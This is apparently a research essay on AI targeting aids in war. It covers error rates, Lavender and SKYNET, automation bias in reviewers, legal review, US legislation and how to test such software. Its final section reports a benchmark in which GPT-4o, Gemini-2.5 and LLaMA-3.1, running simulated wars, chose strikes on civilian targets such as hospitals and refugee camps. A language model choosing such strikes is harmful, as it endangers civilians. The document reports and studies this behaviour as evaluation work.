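More than a quarter of such strikes would fail to hit the intended fighter. To be 95 per cent sure overall, the army would need to be a little over 98 per cent sure at each step. If the 43 per cent list replaced the first 90 per cent step, the combined figure would be 35 per cent.

These failures do not always kill a civilian in the fighter's place, since the house may be empty or another fighter may now have the phone. But an attacker who targets the wrong house has usually not examined the people in it.

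Mistakes are often not independent. A borrowed phone can make both the identification and the location wrong, and B. blamed such phones for most of Lavender's mistakes, as Common Dreams also reported. If the three kinds of mistake always occurred together, the combined figure would be 90 per cent, and if they never did, it would be 70. Finding where a system falls in that range requires following whole cases from the list to the house. The reported check of Lavender may have missed borrowed phones. If staff asked only whether the person named in the file was affiliated with Hamas, they would have counted the entry as correct even if his brother was carrying the phone.

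Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the same problem in American drone strikes, where doubt enters at several levels and decision points. A single score for "confidence in target" hides where the doubt lies. With three separate figures, an officer could at least see whether to order another check of the man's role, his identity or his house.

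### How much evidence lies behind a percentage

Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that a leader's certainty about a target's identity and military value almost always rests on intelligence analysis. A percentage does not show how much analysis was done.

Suppose analysts have thoroughly investigated ten people whose files resemble one man's and found that eight were fighters. For a second man, they have investigated 1,000 such people, of whom 800 were fighters. The estimated probability of being a fighter is 80 per cent for both men, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent for the first and from 77 to 82 per cent for the second. If the next two people investigated in each group turn out to be civilians, the first estimate drops to 67 per cent and the second stays close to 80 per cent.

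Both men would meet Vestner's example threshold of 80 per cent, but the lower end of the first man's range is below even Vestner's 50 per cent minimum. Under Haque's test, an attacker could suspend judgment about the first man. Software can do something similar by applying the threshold to the lower end of the range and abstaining when a file falls below it. It should also show how many independent sources the file has.

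A score based on many past cases can still be wrong if conditions have changed. Suppose that last month the software correctly showed a 43 per cent chance that a marked person was a fighter, and that half of the invented territory's fighters have since left. The software now correctly marks 11,250 fighters and still marks 29,250 civilians, so the chance falls to 28 per cent. If bombing also forces civilians to move house and change phones, the share of civilians wrongly marked might double to 6 per cent, which would lower the chance to 16 per cent. The software would still show 43 per cent in both cases because nobody has altered it.

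Calibration is specific to a place, period and population, so a displayed probability needs a date, just as a sighting does. Shoker and Dorsey write that a model may perform acceptably on a fixed test but behave very differently in a high-pressure targeting workflow, where people have seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

### SKYNET and the search for couriers

An example of the base-rate problem comes from *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides that analysts at the US National Security Agency prepared in June 2012 and The Intercept published in May 2015. The analysts wanted to find al-Qaeda couriers among some 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, seen in Pakistan, and they knew of seven couriers' phones.

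The analysts described each phone by 80 features of its travel and calling patterns. They then held out one known courier at a time, trained a classifier on the others and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and tested whether it could find the missing one. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. When the threshold was set so that the classifier missed half of the couriers, it falsely flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. That rate fell to 0.008 per cent after the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

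These rates are very low, but 0.18 per cent of 55 million is 99,000, which Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also calculated, and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. If there were 100 couriers to find, an invented figure, the better version would catch 50 of them and have a precision of about 1 per cent. The press also published a figure of some 15,000 wrongly classified people, which comes from applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population. But the NSA scanned phone identifiers, and one person may have several.

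The rates rest on little evidence. Each of the seven couriers accounts for 14 percentage points of the miss rate, and 0.008 per cent of the 100,000 test phones is eight phones.

When the analysts ran the improved classifier on all 55 million selectors, the 500 highest-scoring ones included 21 that the NSA was already monitoring, where chance would have produced fewer than one. The classifier had clearly found some pattern, and the analysts took the result as a sign that they were on the right track. But the NSA's interest in a phone does not prove that its owner was a courier, and the other 479 were not under surveillance. A reporter who interviews militants may well travel as a courier does, and the highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muwafak Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the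 Muslim Brotherhood, which he has denied.

How the NSA used such scores is disputed. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises a press investigation in which the statistician Patrick Ball called the methods "ridiculously optimistic". ZME Science quotes his fuller remark, which applied if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it used for training, but the slides describe holding each courier out of the training data. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people* reports a more lasting criticism, that the training data were too few and unrepresentative.

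Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether the scores were used in targeting decisions. An agency that finds a courier has good reason to follow him to his leaders instead of killing him. The slides label their results preliminary and do not link any score to a strike. They therefore do not support the claim that SKYNET killed thousands of people, but they also do not rule out that its later output contributed to some deaths.

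Just Security says the program probably did not select targets on its own, and that such analysis was more likely one source among several. It still warns that scores based on people's associations could gradually replace the legal test of what a person has done. It also notes that far more money and analysis go into finding targets than into confirming that people are civilians. In such a system, a score may rise with each new piece of data while nobody collects the evidence that would lower it.

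## How people check a recommended target before an attack

The human reviewer is often the last person who could look for evidence that lowers a target's score. If software recommends a man because his calls resemble a militant's, and an officer approves the name after reading the same calls, the army learns nothing new about him.

To satisfy the verification duty, a check must add information beyond the score, beginning with independent evidence. RUSI recommends corroborating a positive identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, ideally even when the software rates the identification as almost certain.

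Israel's military uses Gospel, a system that recommends militants' locations as targets. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the military says it aims for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is strong evidence that the recommendation is right if the analyst reached her conclusion from separate information, before seeing Gospel's. If she saw Gospel's recommendation first, the match may show only that she accepted it.

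The officer also needs current information on the person's status. A report that a man commanded a rocket crew last winter does not establish what he does now, or that he is the man in the house tonight.

Finally, the officer checking the target must have the power to refuse it. If her superiors treat a marking as an order, as the Lavender sources described, careful reading will not help. Small procedural details can also weaken this power, because a tired officer will probably approve more often if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation.

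### Precautions before a name reaches the officer

Legal writing on AI targeting aids has focused on the officer who checks a recommended target, especially her time, knowledge and biases. Wolf looks for precautions an army can take before she sees a name. He uses the reports about Lavender as an example, without assuming they are true.

Wolf argues that the verification duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians. In his example, an air force carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target. To protect its pilots, it then orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones, which wastes the earlier work.

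The army's first decision about the software is whether to use it at all. If analysts working by hand make fewer mistakes, the army may have to use that slower method, although Wolf sees no reason why software must always be worse. The army then chooses which features the software should consider. Some features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, make a person a lawful target. Others, such as membership of a chat group, are proxies that tend to occur together with those features.

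An army that relies on proxies should measure how often they are wrong, because otherwise it cannot tell which further precautions are worthwhile. Wolf considers a more complex combination of proxies that would halve the errors but delay the system's use. He points out that this would do far more good if two in ten recommended people were civilians than if one in 100 were. The army must also set a threshold for how closely a person must fit the pattern. In another of Wolf's examples, people who fit it fully are lawful targets 99 per cent of the time, but requiring a full fit would miss half of all the real targets.

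Wolf defines the false positive rate as the share of civilians whom the system marks, but his examples use the share of marked people who are civilians, which is the figure the officer needs.

When a name reaches the officer, she can check the man against a feature that the software has not used, or look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the recommendation seems right. Wolf calls this second check a plausibility test and accepts that it is hard to say how she should conduct it. Later, when another system reports that the man is at home, the army has to ask how often such alerts are wrong.

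The value of an extra check depends on which errors it can catch. Suppose that 20 of 100 recommended people are civilians. Checking only their sex, as the Lavender sources described for junior targets, might remove four women, leaving 16 civilians among 96 names, or 17 per cent. Checking each person's occupation and whether they still have a role in the group might instead remove 15 civilians and, by mistake, five fighters, leaving five civilians among 80 names, or 6 per cent.

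The second check takes time and loses five fighters, and Wolf would let an army take such disadvantages into account. He considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefits outweigh its military disadvantages. This gives commanders a lot of discretion, but Wolf thinks that using a method with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the officers do not correct the errors. The law forbids such attacks, however great the military disadvantages of a more accurate method.

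### Whether reviewers trust the software too much

A check is useful only if officers act on what they find. Automation bias could stop them, and so could its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency of people to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries each identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice said to come from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, those with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting of it, although changing an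 answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much heavier reliance. Their participants briefly saw eight images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had gone with one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in a laboratory study of 135 people and 67 per cent in an online study of 423. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first study and from 65 to 41 in the second, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. The participants were not recruited as a military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting.

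Future officers did better than civilians in the aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to it, against 18 per cent for the civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, which suggests that they consider evidence of reliability. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between cadets and civilians but cannot prove it.

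They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials. This probably overstates the cadets' aversion to AI advice. The number of trials in the calculation is about the same as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, is the experiment closest to the dispute over Gaza. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially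 if the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes. An officer who approves 60 per cent of an analyst's recommendations and 50 per cent of the software's may be equally poor at spotting the wrong names in both. Closing the gap improves decisions only if officers approve more of the correct names without also approving more of the wrong ones.

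In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 short films and decided, as gunners protecting a patrol, whether to shoot an approaching person. Some films had labels like those of object recognition software, either right or wrong. The labels made no significant difference, perhaps because the instructions warned that the labels might be wrong. A sample of 81 could also miss a modest effect.

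Ignoring correct software output can also kill civilians. In one series of films, the cadets made the right decision less often when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions. Kahn and colleagues describe how, in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the correct output of their ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

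The results are easier to reconcile if reliance depends on what else people can see. The Australian cadets could watch the man's hands, and the West Point cadets could compare the wings with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer who gets a name, a score and a voice recording is trained like the cadets but has information closer to what Holbrook's participants had.

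Participants in these three tasks did not have to judge whether someone belonged to an armed group, which may stay unknown for weeks. They also made only 10 or 12 decisions, whereas B. reported handling dozens of names a day. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI in pathology, found that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

Kahn and colleagues add that an army can cause the same harm even if its officers are unbiased, by instructing them to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. They think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. On either account, the commanders who set the rules bear much of the responsibility, and training officers to be more sceptical would not change those rules.

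### What the officer should see

A score beside a name gives an officer little to work with. For an invented man with a membership score of 91, a more useful display might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Not established |
| Last evidence of a combat role | 19 days ago, from one informant |
| Last confirmation that he carries this phone | Six days ago, by voice |
| Last evidence of his location | 40 minutes ago, from the phone |
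| Evidence pointing to civilian status | A water company pays him; his night calls match its shift rota |
| Reason for doubt | The informant may have confused him with a cousin of the same name |
| Check that could resolve it | Show the informant photographs of both men |

The dates are separate because evidence about his role, phone and location goes out of date at different rates. Evidence of civilian status has its own line so that the officer will notice if it is empty and ask whether anyone looked for such evidence. She uses the reason for doubt to decide which check to order. Here the doubt is about which cousin joined the group, so more drone footage of the house would not help.

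Under a civilian default, a person's status starts as "not established". If officers had to press a button to select that entry, they would probably use it too rarely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who saw AI advice became less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to override the advice, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than without AI. An officer has far more at stake than these participants did, but may also be under pressure to produce targets.

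Hiding the score until the officer has recorded her own view may also help. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before any AI advice appears, or advice only on request. Showing that the software is unsure may not be enough. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right but did not significantly improve it where the AI was wrong. People who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The questions were not about targeting, but an army most needs the officer's independent judgment in uncertain cases.

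RUSI wants analysts and commanders to understand how and why a model produced a target and a level of certainty. Wolf doubts that an officer could retrace the whole calculation in the time available. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. The display above avoids much of this problem because it leaves out most of the model's workings and shows evidence about the man, such as a shift rota, that an officer can check without understanding machine learning.

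### How many names an army can check

Suppose that software recommends 300 people a day as targets. One officer can review the whole list in 100 minutes at 20 seconds per person, the review time that B. reported. At 30 minutes per person, the same list takes 150 hours. The table is based on the assumption that an analyst can spend six hours of a shift on reviews.

| Time per name | Hours for 300 names | Analysts needed on duty | Names five analysts can review in a day |
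|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.7 | 1 | All 300 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 9 | 180 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 25 | 60 |
| 2 hours | 600 | 100 | 15 |

Reviewing each day's 300 names for half an hour each requires 25 analysts on duty every day, or 35 on staff if each works five days a week. An army with only five on duty can review 60 names and must leave 240. If it saves those for later, it will have 1,680 unreviewed names after a week, and much of the evidence in the oldest files will need updating. It would do better to treat the unreviewed names as unexamined leads, which leaves those people protected.

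The analysts must also check each target again shortly before an attack. If half the names pass the first review and the second check takes ten minutes per name, the five analysts can review about 51 names a day and clear about 26 for attack.

A quick look can save time if officers may use it only to reject names. Two minutes on each of the 300 names takes ten hours. If that removes 180 obvious mistakes and weak cases, half-hour reviews of the other 120 take 60 hours. The total is 70 hours, which requires 12 analysts instead of 25. If officers may also approve names after a quick look, the army has returned to the short review.

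The time a full review takes can be compared with the number of mistakes it prevents. If a fifth of the 300 people are civilians and a half-hour check catches three-quarters of them, as in the earlier example, the review removes 45 civilians from the list each day. It takes 150 hours of analysts' work, or three hours and 20 minutes for each civilian removed. An army would struggle to argue that this is infeasible for planned strikes on people in their homes.

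Software could reduce the work further. IEMed argues that responsibly developed systems could process more data than people can and give analysts a far more rigorous picture of a potential target, though the result would depend on an army's procedures. While searching for a man's links to militants, the software could also look for a civilian employer, a hospital admission or someone with the same name, and flag a new voice on his phone. It could show each of these as prominently as the evidence against him.

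Suppose this cuts a half-hour review to ten minutes without making it less thorough. The 25 analysts could then review 900 names a day, or keep to 300 and spend the 20 minutes saved on each name on doubts that the software cannot resolve. Only the second choice makes each strike safer for civilians. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people using Maven in the American 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000. This does not show whether the 20 notice as many mistakes.

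Critics expect armies to use the software to pursue more targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people deliberate less when recommendations arrive faster than they can question them, or when an army measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. Shereshevsky worries about volume even when every target is lawful. He contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day. By the half-hour standard, five analysts could easily review 50 names. But armies used to leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all, and software removes some of that limit. In response, he and the lawyer Yuval Shany explore allowing software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, which would also shorten the list for review.

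People can't check recommended targets properly when the software puts names forward faster than they can review them. An army can prevent this by having the software put forward new names only as analysts complete their reviews. Five analysts who each spend six hours a day on half-hour reviews would then receive 60 names a day, even if the software could generate more.

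## How compliance could be tested

An army whose software produces names no faster than its analysts can review them still has to find out how often the reviewed names are wrong, and whether people are removed from the list once they leave their armed group. Testing can answer both questions, preferably before anyone uses the software in a war. International law has a rule about examining new military technology in advance, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only recommends targets.

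### Whether the law requires a review

Article 36 of Protocol I requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer can therefore approve a system on conditions. For a tool like Lavender, one condition might be that analysts use its scores only as leads.

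Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that the software behind a membership score is a "means" of warfare, although the score itself is hard to call a weapon because it injures nobody by itself. He takes "means" to include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. On this test, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and Gospel need legal review because they help people find enemies to attack, while a program that helps aircraft navigate does not. For Buchan, it makes no difference that people make the final decision.

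Article 36 does not bind Israel or the United States as a treaty rule. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that the article is customary law. Its policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army regulation limited a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which would exclude a ranking program.

Israel has called legal review the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, without accepting a duty to conduct one. Buchan counts Israel among the states known to conduct reviews, but an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* states that Israel, unlike the United States, has not adopted them. Buchan also finds a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions, which bind both Israel and the United States. The Conventions require states to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and he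 thinks a state can do this only if it checks a new means of warfare before fielding it.

Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews, although more than 170 have joined the Protocol. The UK government (2016) described a 2015 forum where fourteen states compared their review methods.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja suggest that a state can review software without first settling which treaty definition it meets. The state can ask whether international law regulates any function of the software and, if so, whether its forces can comply with the law when they use it. This seems the better approach for targeting aids, because software that puts people on a list of possible targets performs part of the task of telling fighters from civilians, whichever treaty term describes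 it.

A review can also go out of date. Buchan would require a new one after a "significant" change to a system, but not the continuous review that some states and scholars favour. Retraining the software on a broader definition of "operative" or lowering the threshold changes whom it recommends. Both changes should count as significant, even though an officer may need only a few seconds to lower the threshold.

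### What Congress was considering

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In 2026 both chambers of Congress worked on extending such controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The House text would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including in "target development", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

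*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's more specific text would require systems to record "target selection data and logic" and would create a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions. The same year, the department proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

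Several senators also introduced their own bills, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. Adam Schiff's bill would require an assessment of how people and machines interact, and tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Kirsten Gillibrand's, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require further human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate. They also concentrate on the final decision to use force, although software may have nominated the person as a target long before.

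Elissa Slotkin's bill contains the clearest numerical test. Before the defence secretary could waive its limits on autonomous weapons, the department would have to show that a system's error rate does not exceed that of trained human operators. If lawmakers applied the same test to decision support, it would not limit the total number of mistakes. Suppose a human team finds 50 targets a week and misidentifies 10 per cent of them, or five. Software that finds 1,000 a week and misidentifies 5 per cent would pass the test while making 50 mistakes.

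By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Negotiators from the two chambers usually agree on a joint text for votes in December or January. President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite Directive 3000.09, so the rules for decision support could change without Congress.

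The Senate text keeps the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment". A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft calls similar wording in Slotkin's bill a loophole because the bill does not define "appropriate". Without a definition, testers also cannot measure whether an officer met the standard.

### Writing the test cases

A test needs case files with known correct answers. Lawyers and intelligence analysts can write them about invented people. Each item in a file should carry the date of the event and the date the army learned of it. The tester then asks the software for the person's status at a particular moment, and the software may use only information the army had by then. Several lawyers, working separately, mark each file "protected", "open to attack" or "not settled".

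A tester could write four questions about the man who carried ammunition to the front on days 3 and 17 and left for a bakery at the end of day 20. The table assumes that he never had a continuous combat function and that nobody has evidence of his future plans.

| Moment | Only specific acts count | Repeated participation counts as continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Day 3, during the delivery | Open to attack | Open to attack |
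| Day 10 | Protected | Protected |
| Day 18 | Protected | Open to attack |
| Day 25, after an informant has confirmed the bakery job | Protected | Protected |

On day 18 the lawyers agree about what the man did but disagree about the law. The test should record both answers and score the software against the reading the army has formally adopted. If the lawyers disagree about what the file establishes, the right answer is probably "not settled", and the file should list the check that would help settle it. Disputed files should stay in the test, because removing them all would leave only the easy ones.

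Invented files can show whether the software applies the rules correctly. They are weak evidence of how often it will make mistakes with real surveillance data, because the people who write the files decide what the data contain. The test should therefore also include files on real people whose status the army later established with some confidence, such as suspects it detained and then cleared. These cases will be few and atypical, so the tester should report their results separately.

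Some of the test files must describe fighters whom the law clearly allows the army to attack. Otherwise, software that labelled everyone "protected" would get a perfect score.

### Changing one fact at a time

A tester can change one fact in a file and check which way the output changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it can show a lot even if the tester doesn't know anyone's true status.

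| Starting file | One change | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a rocket crew, seen there last week | A reliable report that he has left for good | He is no longer available as a target |
| The same man | The last sighting is now eight months old | A new check before any attack |
| A fighter open to attack | A report that he is wounded and helpless | "Protected" |
| A man filmed loading heavy containers into a car | Records show that he delivers water for an aid organisation | Less suspicion, and a check of the containers |
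| A clerk with no known role | He moves to a district with many fighters | No move towards attack |
| A suspected courier, "not settled" | Two independent, recent reports of a combat role | A move towards "open to attack" |

The case of the man with the containers resembles a real one. Just Security recounts that an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car.

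A report that a man has left his group may lower his score but still leave him on the list. If his score falls from 91 to 84 and the threshold is 70, the software has failed the test. The tester should therefore check the status that the officer sees as well as the score.

Tests should also check how the software handles reports that arrive out of order. Suppose the army learns on day 22 that the driver now works in a bakery, and on day 26 it receives a delayed report that someone saw him with the armed group on day 15. Software that orders reports by when they arrived, rather than when the events happened, would put him back on the list.

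These tests also help with a problem Buchan raises. A system may separate fighters from civilians very well in trials even though its developers cannot explain how, in which case its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement". If the output changes when a person's address changes but not when the person surrenders, the tester learns something about what the classification depends on, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

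### What to measure

The share of civilians whom the software wrongly marks should be broken down by group. In this invented test, the overall rate looks low.

| Civilians in the test | Number | Wrongly marked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue workers | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| Relatives of fighters | 200 | 14 | 7% |
| Journalists | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Others | 2,650 | 4 | 0.15% |
| Total | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |

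Rescue workers and relatives make up a tenth of the civilians but account for 26 of the 30 mistakes. An army that used the total to decide how carefully to check a rescue worker would underestimate the risk to him by a factor of twelve.

To check calibration, the tester could take 100 files for which the software displayed a probability of about 80 per cent that the person was a fighter. If that figure is right, the number of fighters among them would usually fall between 72 and 88, so a result of 68 would be good evidence that the software overstates the probability. The people in this part of the test must resemble the population where the army will use the software.

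A test of abstention should measure how often the software withholds an answer when the lawyers agree that the evidence is insufficient, and how often it does so when the answer is clear. Suppose the lawyers mark 100 files "not settled", and the software abstains on 60 of them, returns "protected" for 15 and "open to attack" for 25. The 25 "open to attack" answers are the serious failures because they could lead to a strike. The 15 "protected" answers would not, but they might stop analysts from looking further.

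The last measure is removal time, which is how long a name stays usable after the army receives information that should lead to its removal. It runs from the report's arrival until the old entry is gone from every target list and tracking program and no aircrew can still act on it. If a report arrives at 08:00, the main database drops the name at 08:12 and the tracking program keeps its own copy until 13:40, the removal time is five hours and 40 minutes. For the 2019 note about the school at Minab, it would have been years. The tester should publish the slowest cases as well as the average.

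### How many cases a rare error needs

A test without a single mistake can still be too small to show that mistakes are rare. Suppose that the software wrongly marks a share *p* of civilians, and that a tester gives it *n* independent civilian files. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out any error rate at which a perfect result would have had a chance of less than 5 per cent. The limit is the value of *p* for which:

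(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

| Civilian files, no errors | The test supports only an error rate below about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One error in 300 files supports only an error rate below about 1.6 per cent. To bring that limit back under 1 per cent, the tester would need around 470 files in total with no second error.

In the invented territory with 975,000 civilians, an error rate of 1 per cent means 9,750 people wrongly marked. For 95 per cent of marked people to be fighters, the software could wrongly mark only about 0.12 per cent of civilians. Demonstrating such a low rate would take more than 2,400 files without an error. The requirement also applies to each group separately. The perfect score for 50 journalists in the earlier table is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 6 per cent.

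The test files have to be independent, and a tester can easily break this rule by creating many files that differ in only one fact. Suppose 300 files consist of 30 invented people in ten versions each, and the software gets either all ten versions of a person right or all ten wrong. The test then contains 30 independent cases, and a perfect score is evidence only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. Retraining the software also weakens the evidence, because the old results come from a version that the army no longer uses.

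### Testing officers together with the software

The test has to include officers as well as the software, because officers may catch the software's mistakes or add their own. The tester randomly assigns officers to review the same files with or without the software, at the pace they would face in a war. The tester also plants some wrong recommendations among the right ones. These should not be much more common than in practice, because officers who expect planted errors will check more carefully.

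The results might look like this for 1,000 invented files, 200 about civilians and 800 about fighters.

| | Civilians approved for attack | Fighters approved for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 20 | 600 |
| Software alone | 30 | 720 |
| Officers with the software | 44 | 740 |

Here the officers accept 28 of the software's 30 mistakes and add 16 of their own. They find more fighters than before but also approve more than twice as many civilians for targeting. Testing the software and the officers separately would have missed this, and so would reporting only the number of correct decisions, which rises from 780 to 896.

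A system's accuracy can depend on the conditions in which it is used. Just Security describes early tests of Maven in which the software correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. An evacuation might similarly affect a system that ranks people by their phone habits, because hundreds of thousands of civilians move house and borrow phones in the same week.

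### Why true status is hard to know

Testing the software on real people requires finding out who was a fighter, and the best time to do this is before any attack. The army can draw a random sample from the whole population, including people the software did not mark, and have a separate team investigate them without seeing their scores. The team should report cases it cannot settle as unsettled instead of counting them as correct. This kind of study is slow and exposes many innocent people to closer surveillance.

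A strike makes the question harder to answer. The dead cannot explain themselves, their phones may be destroyed, and relatives may have reasons to deny a link to an armed group. The attacker also has an interest in the answer. On 2 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child among the dead were civilians, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

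When Amnesty International took other allegations from Somalia to the command, the command replied that it had assessed the dead to be militants. Brian Castner of Amnesty told The Intercept (2019) that the command seemed not to investigate on the ground, and that none of the 150 people Amnesty interviewed had ever spoken to an official about the attacks.

An army that measures its errors using its own post-strike findings may greatly underestimate them. Suppose that 20 of 100 people killed as targets were civilians, and that investigators recognise only one civilian in ten. The army will record two mistakes and a 2 per cent error rate. If it then adds the other 98 to its list of known fighters and retrains the software on that list, the software will learn from 18 civilians labelled as fighters.

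Official findings can also take a long time. The British civilian harm monitor Airwars reported in August 2026, in *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, that the Pentagon had acknowledged causing these deaths in Yemen in 2025. A force that changes its software every few months would have changed it several times before receiving such a finding.

### A benchmark for language models

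Armed forces have begun to use large language models in planning, and researchers can test these more openly than a classified ranking program. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in simulated wars. In each simulation, one model ran all six invented nations through 14 turns of a crisis. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes, with five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations.

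Each model completed 30 simulations, ten apiece for settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Average dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

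The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and it varied little by region. Drinkall also gave every dual-use and civilian target an expected number of deaths based on three past attacks, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected deaths for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

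Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns can make up to 252 choices, so LLaMA-3.1's average number of civilian strikes per simulation is at least 1.4 per cent of its possible actions. Even a rate that low is serious, because the strikes hit places such as hospitals and refugee camps. The sample is also small. If a model had completed all 30 simulations without a civilian strike, the result would support only the conclusion that it commits breaches in fewer than about 10 per cent of simulations.

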